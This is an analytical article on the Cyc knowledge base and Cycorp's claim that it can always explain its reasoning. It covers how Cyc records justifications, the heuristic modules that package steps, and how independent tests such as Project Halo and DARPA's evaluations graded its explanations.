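# Cyc's explanations of its reasoning and the debate over trustworthy AI

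## What Cyc is and what Cycorp claims about its explanations

Cyc (pronounced "sike", from "encyclopedia") is a computer system that combines a very large store of common-sense knowledge, most of it written by hand, with programs that draw conclusions from it. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984, and Cycorp, the company that grew out of it, develops and sells the system. Cyc is a form of symbolic AI, which works on explicit statements and rules. Today's chatbots are neural networks, which learn numerical patterns from large amounts of data. Cycorp has long argued that this difference matters for trust, because a person can ask Cyc why it gave an answer and get back the facts and rules that led to it. In the company's view, a neural network cannot offer this.

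### The project and the company

Lenat started Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He expected software to keep making foolish mistakes outside narrow specialties until it had the knowledge that every adult has. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a paper that Lenat co-wrote at Cycorp, illustrates the point with the sentence "President Abraham Lincoln was assassinated". Anyone who understands it also knows that Lincoln was not president two months later, that he was not alive 300 years earlier, and that nobody can assassinate a chair. Writers leave such facts out because readers already know them.

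This is also why Lenat wanted people to enter the knowledge by hand. A fact like "once people die, they stay dead" hardly ever appears in a textbook or an almanac, so a program that learned by reading would not come across it. Reading also takes common sense, because grammar alone does not always show what a word refers to. In "The police arrested the protestors because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the protestors. Lenat concluded that people had to enter a broad base of knowledge by hand before a machine could learn from text. Panton and colleagues describe the original plan as a series of ten-year efforts, first to build the knowledge base, then to work on language understanding and dialogue, and then on automated discovery. The team expected to write down at least a million facts.

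Cycorp's *Technology Overview*, a 2021 document for prospective customers, says the knowledge base contains more than 25 million rules and assertions about some 1.5 million concepts and took more than 2,000 person-years to build. The number of rules and assertions is hard to interpret. Cycorp's own *Frequently Asked Questions* page warns against judging a knowledge base by quantity, because having few falsehoods and being able to reason quickly also matter, and these goals can conflict.

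The project left MCC at the end of 1994 and became Cycorp, with Lenat as chief executive. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) reported that he died on August 31, 2023, aged 72. It is difficult to establish from outside what has happened to the company since. It presents itself as an Austin firm and the leading provider of "Machine Reasoning AI", but its leadership page has an entry in memory of Lenat and names nobody else. The *Technology Overview* lists customers in energy, banking and health care, but names few of them besides the US Department of Defense and the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. In an April 2025 essay that Tsai (2025) quotes, Yuxi Liu called Cyc a failure as a route to general intelligence. Liu found the company financially stable, but described its known commercial uses as standard work in expert systems and data integration.

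Few outsiders have been able to check Cycorp's claims about Cyc's explanations. Cycorp gave away a partial version, OpenCyc, from 2002 until around 2017, but the full system remains proprietary. The software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat promised him access to Cyc several times but that he never got it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that its being closed may be the reason. This is awkward for a system sold on its transparency, because a customer may be able to see the reasons for an answer, but a researcher who wants to test how good those reasons are mostly has to rely on what Cycorp has published.

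### How Cyc states what it knows

The basic unit of the knowledge base is the assertion, a single statement such as "dogs have four legs". Cyc stores it in CycL, a formal language that its developers based on mathematical logic. Cycorp gives this one as:

`(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)`

In English, this means that every dog has four legs as anatomical parts. CycL can also express much more complex ideas, including statements about other statements ("Casey believes that Lara had coffee with breakfast"), which simpler formats for storing facts handle badly.

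Some dogs have three legs, so Cyc marks the assertion as default true, meaning that it holds unless there is evidence of an exception. A few assertions, mostly definitions such as "all dogs are mammals", hold without exception, and Cyc marks those differently. Almost everything else in the knowledge base is default true. Even when Cyc's logic is flawless, an explanation that relies on premises that are usually right is a strong argument rather than a proof.

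A rule is an assertion of the form "if this, then that". One rule can replace millions of more specific assertions. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) illustrates this with the question of why Mickey Mouse and Bullwinkle the Moose are not the same individual. Cyc's developers could have entered "no moose is a mouse" and a similar line for every other pair of animals and plants, but the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would have required about a hundred million lines. They wrote one rule instead: if neither of two biological groups is a subgroup of the other, assume that they have no members in common.

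Both characters are fictional, which creates another difficulty. Bart Simpson is a boy in the fourth grade and also a cartoon character, but no cartoon character is a real boy. Cyc avoids the contradiction by placing every assertion in a microtheory, a named context whose assertions share assumptions. "Bart is a fourth-grader" belongs to the microtheory for *The Simpsons*, and "Bart is a cartoon character" belongs to the one for the real world. Assertions have to agree only within a microtheory. Cyc can therefore also hold the traffic laws of both England and the United States, or the opinions of two experts who disagree.

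Cyc's inference engine derives answers from all this. Panton and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether the Earth can run a marathon. Nobody needed to enter an answer, because the engine can combine the general conclusion that inanimate objects cannot run marathons with the fact that the Earth is an inanimate object. In practice, the engine is a collection of more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs, which matters a good deal for what Cyc can record about its own work.

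### Why people call neural networks opaque

A neural network stores what it has learned in a different form. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new number on. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over a vast number of examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A large language model, the kind of network behind current chatbots, learns to predict text in this way. It will output "four" when asked how many legs a dog has, so in some sense the weights contain that fact. But no line in the model's file states it, and the weights that help produce this answer also help produce countless others. An engineer can print every number in the network and still be unable to tell from them why it answered as it did. Such networks are called "opaque" for this reason,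 not because anyone is hiding something. Lenat and Marcus write that in such models "neither knowledge nor reasoning is explicit". Calling a network opaque leaves open whether it can give a useful account of its answers in some other way.

### An older idea: programs that answer "why" and "how"

Explaining an answer by showing the rules behind it goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, before Cyc. These programs held a specialist's knowledge as a set of if-then rules. The best known is MYCIN, which gave advice on blood infections. Under a typical MYCIN rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, rated at 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

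*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital, and the user types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN prints its current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, and the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection did not start in the hospital, the rule points to a particular family of bacteria. When the user types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that the category helps to identify the organism. The command HOW shows the basis for something MYCIN has already established. MYCIN cites another rule by number for the finding about oxygen, but for the stain result it prints "You said so" and the number of the question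 that the user had answered.

As MYCIN worked, it built a "history tree" that recorded every goal, the questions and rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. Programmers had assembled the rules from about 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the system could translate any rule into readable text. The program moved up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. Its explanations were faithful, meaning they reported the steps that had actually produced the advice, because the program used the same rules to give advice and to explain it.

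Users soon found the limits of these explanations. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of fifteen years of such work, describes a problem that William Clancey, one of the MYCIN researchers, met when he tried to teach students with its rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under seven because the drug discolors young children's teeth, but the experts left that reason out of the rule. MYCIN could show that it had followed the rule but could not justify the rule itself. Southwick summarizes the problem as "Shallow rules give shallow explanations." The explanations also included rules that programmers had added only for bookkeeping or speed, which did not help users.

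Later systems were designed to fix this. Clancey's NEOMYCIN stored its strategy explicitly, so it could explain that it was asking about past hospital stays to fill out the medical history. William Swartout's XPLAIN generated the working program from more basic medical knowledge and kept the links between the two, so it could cite that knowledge when a user wanted a rule justified. A system named Joe recorded who had entered each piece of data and when. Much of what Cycorp offers as explanation therefore has a precedent in expert systems, and Cyc mainly adds broader underlying knowledge.

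### The car with measles

Lenat had a favorite story about why that breadth was needed. According to Stanford Magazine, a program in the 1980s diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles. Panton and colleagues, citing a 1990 book by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha, write that the program was an expert system for skin diseases and the "patient" was a 1969 Chevrolet. The program based its diagnosis on answers that the car had reddish-brown spots on its body and no more of them on the trunk than elsewhere.

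The car had rust. The program's rules may have been correct for the spots a doctor might see on a person, but it lacked the knowledge that inanimate objects don't get diseases, which is so obvious that no dermatologist would think of mentioning it. If the program had offered MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands, it would have printed a chain of rules about the color and position of spots. Every step would have been readable and faithful to what the program did, but a chain of this kind doesn't show which statement was missing, only which ones the program used.

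Still, anyone who read that chain while standing next to the car would have seen the mistake at once, and a bare verdict of "measles" gives a reader less to work with. A readable chain helps most when its reader knows more than the program about the point where the reasoning went wrong. Everyone has that advantage with rust, but many users will not have it with drug interactions or bank regulation.

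### The claim

The opening section of Cycorp's 2021 *Technology Overview* states that where reasoning has to be transparent and answers open to audit, machine learning "can never give an explicit step-by-step explanation" of how it reached a conclusion, "but Cyc always can". This is a company's claim about its own product, in a brochure that also covers installation and puts Cycorp's past investment at a quarter of a billion dollars. Cyc's backers had made more modest claims before. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) described a project in which Cyc was to find patients for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic and give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice. The 2021 claim is far stronger because it allows no exceptions. It would be false if even one machine-learning system could explain its reasoning step by step, or if Cyc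 could not account for even one of its conclusions.

"Explanation" also has several meanings here, and Cyc could provide one kind of explanation without providing the others. The most basic kind is a record of the reasoning. The *Technology Overview* says that Cyc keeps the arguments for and against each conclusion, and that each argument consists of chains showing the facts, rules and inference methods used. For "always" to be true, this record must exist and match what the system did, even when one of the 1,100 specialized programs found the answer by a shortcut.

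Cycorp says that Cyc's chains of reasoning end in provenance, the record of who or what supplied a piece of knowledge, in what context, and when. Panton and colleagues give the example "This rule was entered by Doug Lenat on March 2, 1986". A user who doubts a rule then knows whom to ask and how old the rule is. Provenance doesn't establish that the rule is correct, because even excellent doctors could have supplied the rules that led a program to diagnose a Chevrolet with measles.

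Finally, Cycorp claims that a user can follow Cyc's explanations. Cyc's arguments may run to a thousand steps, according to Cycorp, and almost nobody would read a thousand lines of CycL. So the system translates the argument into English, selects a few steps to suit the particular user, and lets the user ask for more detail at any point. A short version of a long argument omits most of it, and a complete record in the machine does not guarantee that the user understands it. In 1991, Southwick observed that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He suggested judging an explanation by whether its reader can act on the conclusion or reject it.

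## How Cyc records the reasons for a conclusion

Cyc keeps a list of the items that led to each answer, and a person can trace many of those items to whoever supplied them. Lenat and Marcus illustrate how a program can arrive at such a list by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, and if so, why. The question does not mention love or happiness, so the program has to supply the knowledge that connects a toddler's walking with a parent's expression.

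### From the question to the answer

The first task is to express the situation in logic. Let p be the person watching, d the daughter and e the event. The situation then becomes a set of statements: p is a person, d is p's daughter, p sees e, the action in e is walking, and d performs it. One more statement rules out any earlier event in which d walked, which captures the word "first". The question is whether the following is true:

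`expressionDuring(p, e, Smiling)`

Lenat and Marcus assume six common-sense rules that can connect the two:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of her parent's children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
- A person's first step is an important achievement.
- People are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something important.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

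In logical notation, the first of these is:

`(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))`

The symbol ∀ means "for any", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "it follows that". The line therefore means that a person x who has a child y loves y.

The program now adds the opposite of what it is trying to prove, `¬expressionDuring(p, e, Smiling)`, where ¬ means "not", and looks for a contradiction. At each step, it tries to match part of one statement with part of another by filling in their variables, a process called unification. If they match, it combines the two statements into a new one. The rules about daughters and about loving one's children combine into "people love their daughters". Together with the facts of the situation, this gives `loves(p, d)`, meaning that this parent loves this girl.

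The other rules complete the chain. Since p sees the event, p knows that d is walking. d has never walked before, so this is her first step and an important achievement. p knows that someone p loves has achieved something important, so p is happy and therefore smiling. But the program has assumed that p is not smiling. It takes the situation and the rules as given, so it rejects that assumption and answers yes. The chain without that assumption is the answer to "why". A full version would need a few more statements that Lenat and Marcus do not list, such as that a person's daughter is also a person.

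The contradiction shows only that these statements cannot all be true. The program rejects the assumption that p is not smiling, but one of the rules could be wrong in this case instead, because the rules are only default true. For example, an overjoyed parent may be crying rather than smiling.

Cyc can also work backward from a question. In a step that Cycorp's *Glossary* calls transformation, Cyc uses a rule to replace a question with others that would settle it. For example, "Is p smiling?" would become "Did this event make p happy?", which would lead to questions about whether p loves d and what d has achieved. When a question is simple enough, specialized code answers it directly, in a step Cycorp calls removal.

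### What Cyc stores

An answer comes with a justification, which Cycorp defines as a list of supports that show why Cyc returned that answer. A support is either an assertion or a package that represents reasoning done by a module. If Cyc used the chain above to answer the first-step question, the justification would contain the six rules and the facts about p, d and e.

Cyc also keeps reasons for the assertions themselves. If a person or another program entered an assertion, Cyc attaches an asserted argument, which records who stated it and when. If Cyc inferred the assertion, it attaches a deduction, which Cycorp's glossary page *Deduction* describes as a data structure that lists the premises from which the assertion follows, including one rule. An assertion can have both an asserted argument and a deduction, for example when an employee enters something that Cyc had already inferred.

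A stored deduction therefore covers a single step. Cycorp's *Features of MELD* (1998), a manual for a formal language used in the Cyc knowledge base, likewise describes the justification of an inferred statement as an outline of the final step of an argument. To recover a longer chain, a person or program has to look up the reasons for each premise, then the reasons behind those, until only outside sources remain.

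Cyc keeps only some of its working permanently. It stores the deductions that it makes in advance, as soon as someone adds the facts that a rule needs. *The Cyc System* (Siegel, Goolsbey and colleagues, 2004) describes "problem stores", which hold intermediate results for a question in temporary memory so that the inference engine can resume without repeating steps. Specialists can examine an inference, even a failed one, in the inference browser, which shows the rules and facts that Cyc used, the transformations it made and the microtheories it could draw on. People can study an answer months later only if someone has saved this material.

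The knowledge base will also have changed by then. Siegel and colleagues explain that each running copy of Cyc logs its changes in files called transcripts. When the transcripts grow long, Cycorp saves a new base copy of the knowledge base and starts new ones. To reconstruct the information Cyc had when it made an old decision, an investigator would need the base copy in use at the time and its transcripts. If Cyc had looked up a figure in a customer's database, the investigator would also need the value stored there at the time.

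### Withdrawing a conclusion

These records also let Cyc correct itself. Suppose Cyc has stored the conclusion that p loves d, and somebody discovers that d is a neighbor's child. Removing the statement "d is p's daughter" should also remove the conclusions that depend on it. Cyc's truth maintenance system does this. Cycorp's *Truth Maintenance System* explains that it can do so because Cyc stores each assertion with all the arguments for it.

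The records have to link in both directions. A deduction leads from a conclusion back to its premises, and, as Cycorp's *Dependent* describes, Cyc can also find the conclusions that use an assertion as a premise. *Implementing Retraction*, a computer science course page from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the general method. When someone withdraws a statement, the program checks each conclusion that depended on it and withdraws those that have no support left. If p had separately told the system "I love d", that asserted argument would still support the conclusion that p loves d, so only the conclusion's justification would change. The conclusion that p is smiling would also remain, because the rule about happiness requires only that p loves d, not that d is p's daughter.

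Cyc often rechecks supports immediately, but Cycorp notes that it rechecks some packaged supports only when a user runs a command called "Redo TMS". Until then, a conclusion can stay in the knowledge base after its support is gone. Truth maintenance, as Cycorp describes it, covers only the knowledge base, so removing a conclusion does not undo a decision that somebody has already based on it. Lenat and Marcus write that in some critical applications a trustworthy AI might have to tell people that it is retracting an earlier answer.

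### Weighing arguments for and against

Because most rules have exceptions, Cyc can often find good arguments on both sides of a question. Lenat and Marcus imagine a Spaniard named Fred who lives in the city of Vitoria. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, which is a reason to think that Fred does. But if most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque at home, there is also a reason to think that Fred speaks Basque. A weaker argument against Basque is that few people in the world speak it.

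Cyc gathers the arguments it can find and uses further rules to decide which ones to prefer. One rule favors specific arguments over general ones. Living in Vitoria is more specific than being Spanish, so Cyc prefers the argument for Basque. According to the 1998 manual, Cyc believes a statement if it has at least one argument in favor and if, for every argument against, it has an argument in favor that it prefers. Cyc prefers the argument from Vitoria to both opposing arguments, so it believes the statement "Fred mainly speaks Basque at home".

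Other preferences depend on truth values. Panton and colleagues list five: monotonically true, default true, unknown, default false and monotonically false. "Monotonically" means without exception. If one rule makes a statement monotonically true and another makes it default false, Cyc follows the first, other things being equal. According to Cycorp, when strong arguments conflict and Cyc has no basis for preferring either side, it accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

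Seeing the losing arguments lets a reader dispute Cyc's choice between arguments as well as the premises. The premise about Vitoria is a supposition. If most people there speak Spanish at home, the preference for specific arguments would lead Cyc to the wrong answer, and a reader who knew the city could spot the error from the record.

However, the record can contain only arguments that Cyc found. Cyc has limited time and other resources, and it interrupts modules that exceed their limits. If a justification shows no argument against a conclusion, there may be none, or Cyc may have stopped before finding one. An auditor would need to know the limits and whether the search reached them.

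### The modules that do the fast work

The method in the first-step example is too slow for a knowledge base of Cyc's size, so Cycorp stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote specialized code for each. These programs, which Cycorp calls heuristic-level modules, are the 1,100 reasoning programs mentioned earlier. Cyc had 20 of them in 1989, according to Lenat and Marcus.

One module handles transitive relations, such as physical location. A general program might need to follow dozens of links, from the city to the state and so on outward, to establish that Austin is in the Milky Way. The module works out all such connections ahead of time and stores them, so it can look up the answer in one step. Narrower modules apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. Cyc chooses the most efficient module that can make progress on a problem, then does the same with whatever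 remains.

New modules often come from cases in which Cyc gets the right answer too slowly. Cycorp's staff show Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts and ask how they avoid so many steps. The programmers then turn the experts' shortcut into code. This makes Cyc faster, but it removes steps that a reader could have followed in an explanation.

Cyc once used a general theorem prover as a last resort. Siegel and colleagues still listed it in 2004, alongside hundreds of heuristic modules. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that Cycorp had "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about a decade earlier, after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. According to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

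By that account, Cyc lost no answers and therefore no explanations. Cyc also still applies rules one after another, as in the backward steps described above. But in practice specialized code does much of the reasoning, so the paper's worked example, which follows the general method of theorem proving, could easily mislead readers about how Cyc normally reaches its answers.

### Steps that stand for code

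Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc produces "a complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" of the reasoning behind each argument, with the provenance of every fact and rule used. Cycorp's *HL support* describes a more limited record. An HL (heuristic-level) support is a package that replaces justifications that are "either impractical or impossible to manifest". One package can represent thousands or even millions of justifications. Some packages can always be broken down into assertions alone, but others represent reasoning that programmers have written as code.

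An auditor could in principle expand a package that stands for a long series of location links and check each link. A package that stands for a calculation in code may have no series of assertions to expand. The trace can still list the package, and in that sense it accounts for every step, but the auditor cannot see how the code got from its input to its output. Cycorp's claim that Cyc can "always" give an explicit step-by-step explanation is therefore too strong, unless "the module returned this result" counts as a step.

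This matters little when the result is easy to check by other means. An auditor can put a solution back into a quadratic equation, or count the atoms on both sides of a chemical equation, without knowing how the program found the answer. It is harder to check a module's report that no record in a large database meets some condition, because the auditor may have to repeat the whole search.

To check such a step properly, an auditor would need to know which version of the module ran, what information it received and what it returned. They would also need its source code, or at least a precise description of what it should compute, and a copy of the knowledge base from that time so they could run the module again. Rerunning the same module would not reveal a mistake in its code, so a separately written program would be a better test. Cyc's truth maintenance doesn't provide this independent check,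 since it relies on dedicated modules to verify packaged supports. Outsiders have little information about these modules, whose entry in Cycorp's public glossary is one sentence and a few cross-references, followed by a section marked for employees only.

### Why a long chain can fail

Even if an auditor could inspect every step, the conclusion might be false. Lenat and Marcus warn that logic can lead to error, especially when a chain is very long and each step is only usually true. A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose that each step in an argument holds 95% of the time and that the steps fail independently of one another. The chance that all ten steps of an argument hold is:

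0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or about 60%

With a hundred steps that each hold 99% of the time, it is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37%

Under the same assumptions, each step in the thousand-step chains that Cycorp describes would have to hold about 99.99% of the time for the whole chain to hold 90% of the time.

These figures are only an illustration and do not measure Cyc's accuracy. Cyc's truth values are not probabilities, and "default true" does not mean "true 95% of the time". The 1998 manual describes a separate, optional way to attach probabilities to assertions. Many steps in a real chain, such as "a daughter is a child", have no exceptions and add no risk. Failures may also be related. If ten steps each hold 95% of the time, the whole chain could hold anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two steps ever fail at once, to 95%, if they always fail together.

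A failed argument can also have a true conclusion. The parent in the example may feel nothing about the child's first step and be smiling at a joke. The 60% is the chance that every step of the argument holds, so the chance that the conclusion is true may be higher. Cyc may also have a second argument that does not depend on the faulty premise.

Researchers can test a long chain of reasoning by looking for consequences they can check separately. Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc searched for causal chains that could explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. One chain ran from a mutation, through a protein and a series of reactions, to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could look up in the patient database.

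## How the record is explained to users, and the evidence that it helps

Cyc keeps its records in CycL, which few of Cycorp's customers can read. By 2005 the company had a system that let people ask Cyc questions and read its reasoning in English. Outside graders have scored Cyc's explanations in at least two tests, but both took place more than twenty years ago, and neither measured whether the explanations helped anyone notice a wrong answer.

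### From question to explanation

A user composes a question from English templates. *KRAKEN* (Matthews, 2004), Cycorp's final report on a project for the US defense research agency DARPA, gives "OBJECT1 is what distance from OBJECT2?" as one of the ready-made questions that military experts could adapt and combine. Cyc first looks for an answer by deduction and keeps the facts, rules and calculations of any successful proof in memory. It then reasons about the proof to work out how best to present it. The user gets the answer and the chain of reasoning in English, and can open a step to see the outside source behind it if Cyc has a reference.

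Matthews reproduces an explanation from a chemistry project. The question asks for the dissociation constant of the base paired with benzoic acid, a measure of how strongly the base reacts with water. Cyc first restates the question, including the acid's constant, 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. It then states the general rule that the base's constant equals K<sub>w</sub>, the constant for water, divided by the acid's constant, and cites section 16.8 of a chemistry textbook. Finally, it applies the rule and gets 1.5873 × 10⁻¹⁰.

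A student could follow this and look up the rule. But the explanation never gives the value of K<sub>w</sub>, about 10⁻¹⁴ at room temperature, so a reader who doesn't know it cannot check the division. It does include a line rounding the result to 1.59 × 10⁻¹⁰, a step that Cyc labels trivial.

Cyc assembles its English automatically from small parts, so it can describe any step without someone writing the text in advance. The sentences are often clumsy, and some of the wordiness is deliberate. For example, "You enjoy basketball" could mean that you like playing it or watching it, so Cyc uses a longer wording when a user has to choose between the two meanings. Nearly two decades later, Lenat and Marcus still called the English somewhat stilted.

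The military experts also had to read Cyc's English versions of their own questions. One question was about high ground more than 0.25 kilometers and at most 18 kilometers from a route of advance. In Cyc's version, "18 kilometers are less than or equal to DISTANCE", which means the high ground must be at least 18 kilometers away. The mistake may be in the question, in Cyc's translation or only in the printed report. Matthews describes the English as clumsy but intelligible to the experts, but a reader can understand the words and still miss that the condition is reversed.

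### Guesses that the user can reject

If deduction fails, Cyc can use abduction, which fills a gap in an argument with a plausible guess. The answer is then provisional. The explanation includes the guess, and the user can confirm or deny it.

The earlier example of the child's first steps shows how this could work. Suppose Cyc has no information on whether the child is the watching person's daughter. It might guess that she is and conclude that the person is smiling. A user who knows that the person is a passing stranger could reject the guess, which would remove a premise from the argument. This is an advantage over an answer that hides its assumptions, but it depends on the user knowing whether the guess is true. A user who confirms a guess because it sounds reasonable adds no evidence for it.

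### What a short explanation leaves out

Panton and colleagues print part of a simple example, Cyc's proof that the Earth cannot run a marathon. Most adults would be satisfied with the explanation "The Earth is an inanimate object, and inanimate objects can't run marathons." This leaves out Cyc's separate proof that inanimate objects can't run marathons, which a child who asked "Why can't they?" would need. It also leaves out the context, which matters because a planet in a cartoon might have legs and be able to run a marathon.

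These omissions are harmless because readers can fill them in, but readers may not be able to do so in an argument of hundreds of steps about a drug or a loan. Lenat and Marcus write that an explanation should be as concise as appropriate, and that the system should choose the details based on what the user knows or probably knows and how much time the user has. They also warn that an AI can seem condescending if it says too much and is easy to misunderstand if it says too little.

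Cyc therefore has to estimate what its reader knows. If it wrongly treats an interaction between two drugs as something a doctor already knows, it may leave out the step the doctor would have disputed. The doctor can still ask for more detail, but would first have to suspect a problem in that part of the argument.

### When Cyc finds no answer

Cyc's explanations start from a proof, so when it can't answer a question, it has no proof to explain. Chalupsky and Russ (2002), in *WhyNot*, list several possible causes of such failures: a fact or rule may be missing or wrong, the program may have a bug or have run out of time, or the user may have asked something other than what they meant. Cycorp (2021) describes inference parameters as the "knobs and switches" that encourage some methods, discourage others and limit the search, so a question that fails under one setting may succeed under another.

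Specialists can examine a failed search in the inference browser. But a search can branch in many directions, and Chalupsky and Russ write that finding the fault by hand is difficult for knowledge engineers and often impossible for other users. At the University of Southern California, they built a separate tool, WhyNot, and connected it to a version of Cyc with more than a million facts and 35,000 rules. WhyNot looks for arguments that would have worked if one or two more facts had been true.

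One of their examples, on a small set of facts separate from Cyc, asks whether a man named Fred speaks German. The system knows only that Fred is a person and that Phil is one of his parents, so it answers "unknown". WhyNot then offers two incomplete arguments:

- If Phil was born in Germany, his native language is German, and Fred speaks it too (score 0.708).
- If Fred is a citizen of Germany, he speaks German (score 0.556).

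WhyNot scores a set of premises by taking a weighted average:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a premise, and s is 1 if the premise is true according to the system's knowledge and 0 if the system has no information about it. Premises that are nearly always true, such as "Fred is a person", count for less. A premise that is false according to the system's knowledge invalidates the whole argument, and each further rule in a chain lowers the score. The argument about Phil scores higher because more of its premises are already known. The score does not measure whether Phil is more likely to have been born in Germany than Fred is to be a German citizen.

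The suggestions can also mislead. When a user asked Cyc whether anthrax can lethally infect animals, Cyc found no answer. It had the fact that anthrax can infect mammals and a rule that would extend this to any kind of mammal, so WhyNot presented "animals are a kind of mammal" as the missing fact. That is false. The problem was that the question was too general, and the user had to work that out. WhyNot took about 30 seconds to produce the suggestion the first time and less than five seconds after that.

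### How graders marked Cyc's explanations

Project Halo provides the clearest independent test. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to know whether existing systems could answer college-level chemistry questions and explain their answers. It hired teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise. Each had four months to put 70 pages of a textbook into formal language. Vulcan then locked copies of the systems on its own servers and released 100 new questions, 50 of them multiple choice. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions, and a committee checked that they had not added information.

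Three chemistry professors, working independently, marked 168 answers and parts of answers. They gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1 point for correctness and, separately, 0, 0.5 or 1 for its explanation. The averages were:

| Team | Correctness | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

Cycorp came last for both correctness and explanation, but the explanation score depended partly on correctness. A system that gave no answer gave no explanation, and the professors rarely rewarded an explanation of a wrong answer. SRI and Ontoprise each earned about 0.73 explanation points for every point for correctness, and Cycorp earned about 0.65. At the other teams' rate, Cycorp would have scored about 27% for explanation instead of 24%, so most of its 12-point explanation gap to SRI came from having fewer correct answers. Some of those losses had little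 to do with chemistry, because Cycorp's system sometimes ruled out wrong options on multiple-choice questions but got no credit for returning more than one letter.

The rest of the gap came from Cyc's explanations. SRI and Ontoprise had people write explanation texts for the rules they considered important. Cyc could already put every step into English, so Cycorp's staff had to decide what to leave out, and they left in too much. Some explanations ran to more than 16 pages, although one of the professors thought no question needed more than half a page. The professors seldom found errors in Cyc's explanations, but they complained that the important chemistry was buried under trivial steps, especially arithmetic. They found Cyc's explanations the hardest of the three to understand.

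This result seriously challenges the idea that a more complete record makes a better explanation. It does not establish how good Cyc's explanations are today, because the system tested used only part of the knowledge base, and Matthews reports that the project led Cycorp to improve how it lays out explanations and filters out uninteresting steps. The professors were also marking to the standards of a student exam, which reward brevity, while an auditor looking for an error might prefer a longer account.

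Cyc had done better in a test DARPA ran in 1998. Cycorp's team, led by the company Teknowledge, competed against a team led by another contractor, SAIC, to answer questions about international crises. Graders scored more than 1,500 answers from 0 to 3 for correctness, explanation, sources and the formal version of the question. The Cyc-based system answered more questions, and its lead grew when the graders added optional criteria, which included whether a layperson could understand the explanation.

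The organizers also looked at the lowest of each answer's four scores, because a user might reject a system that failed in any one respect. By this measure, the Cyc-based system did well (a lowest score of 2 or 3) about twice as often as its rival, but neither did very well. On one set of questions, one of the systems got full marks for correctness about 70% of the time but full marks on everything only about 20% of the time. That gap may be due as much to weak sources or badly translated questions as to poor explanations. The comparison is also a limited test of Cyc itself, because SAIC's system used Cyc's most general concepts too.

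Later DARPA tests of Cyc ran from 2000 to 2004. In the last one, three military experts entered between 40 and 52 assertions an hour, according to Matthews. This suggests that people without training in logic could add to Cyc's knowledge quickly, but it does not show how well they understood the reasoning behind Cyc's answers.

### Uses in medicine

Cycorp says that at the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc cut the time researchers needed to get an acceptable answer from two weeks to between two and five minutes. That would be a large gain in speed, but it doesn't show whether Cyc's explanations helped. Panton and colleagues describe how Cyc can translate a question into database queries and combine the results, which could save days of work even if nobody read an explanation. To find out what the explanations add, the clinic could give some researchers only the answers and others the answers with Cyc's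 reasons, include some wrong answers, and count how many each group caught.

The project on genetic mutations made more direct use of Cyc's reasoning, since researchers could test the causal chain to osteoporosis by checking its prediction about vitamin D. If the patient data had contradicted that prediction, at least one link would have been in doubt. A correct prediction supports the chain without proving it, because a different mechanism could also raise vitamin D. The number of chains Cyc proposed also matters, because a program that suggests enough plausible mechanisms will get some predictions right by luck. Researchers would therefore have to count the failures along with the successes.

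### Who can check a private knowledge base

In *Cyc*, the 2025 essay that judged the project a failure, Liu says Cycorp's "secrecy and insularity" made matters worse and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. In a copy of the essay on neonvagabond.xyz, Liu attributes the secrecy partly to Lenat, who had not released the code of his earlier programs and was unimpressed by open source. Liu says most public information about Cyc disappeared around 2015, when Cycorp turned to commercial work. The secrecy makes both Cyc's intelligence and its explanations hard to assess. Liu mainly criticizes the intelligence, and a system can explain itself well without being generally intelligent.

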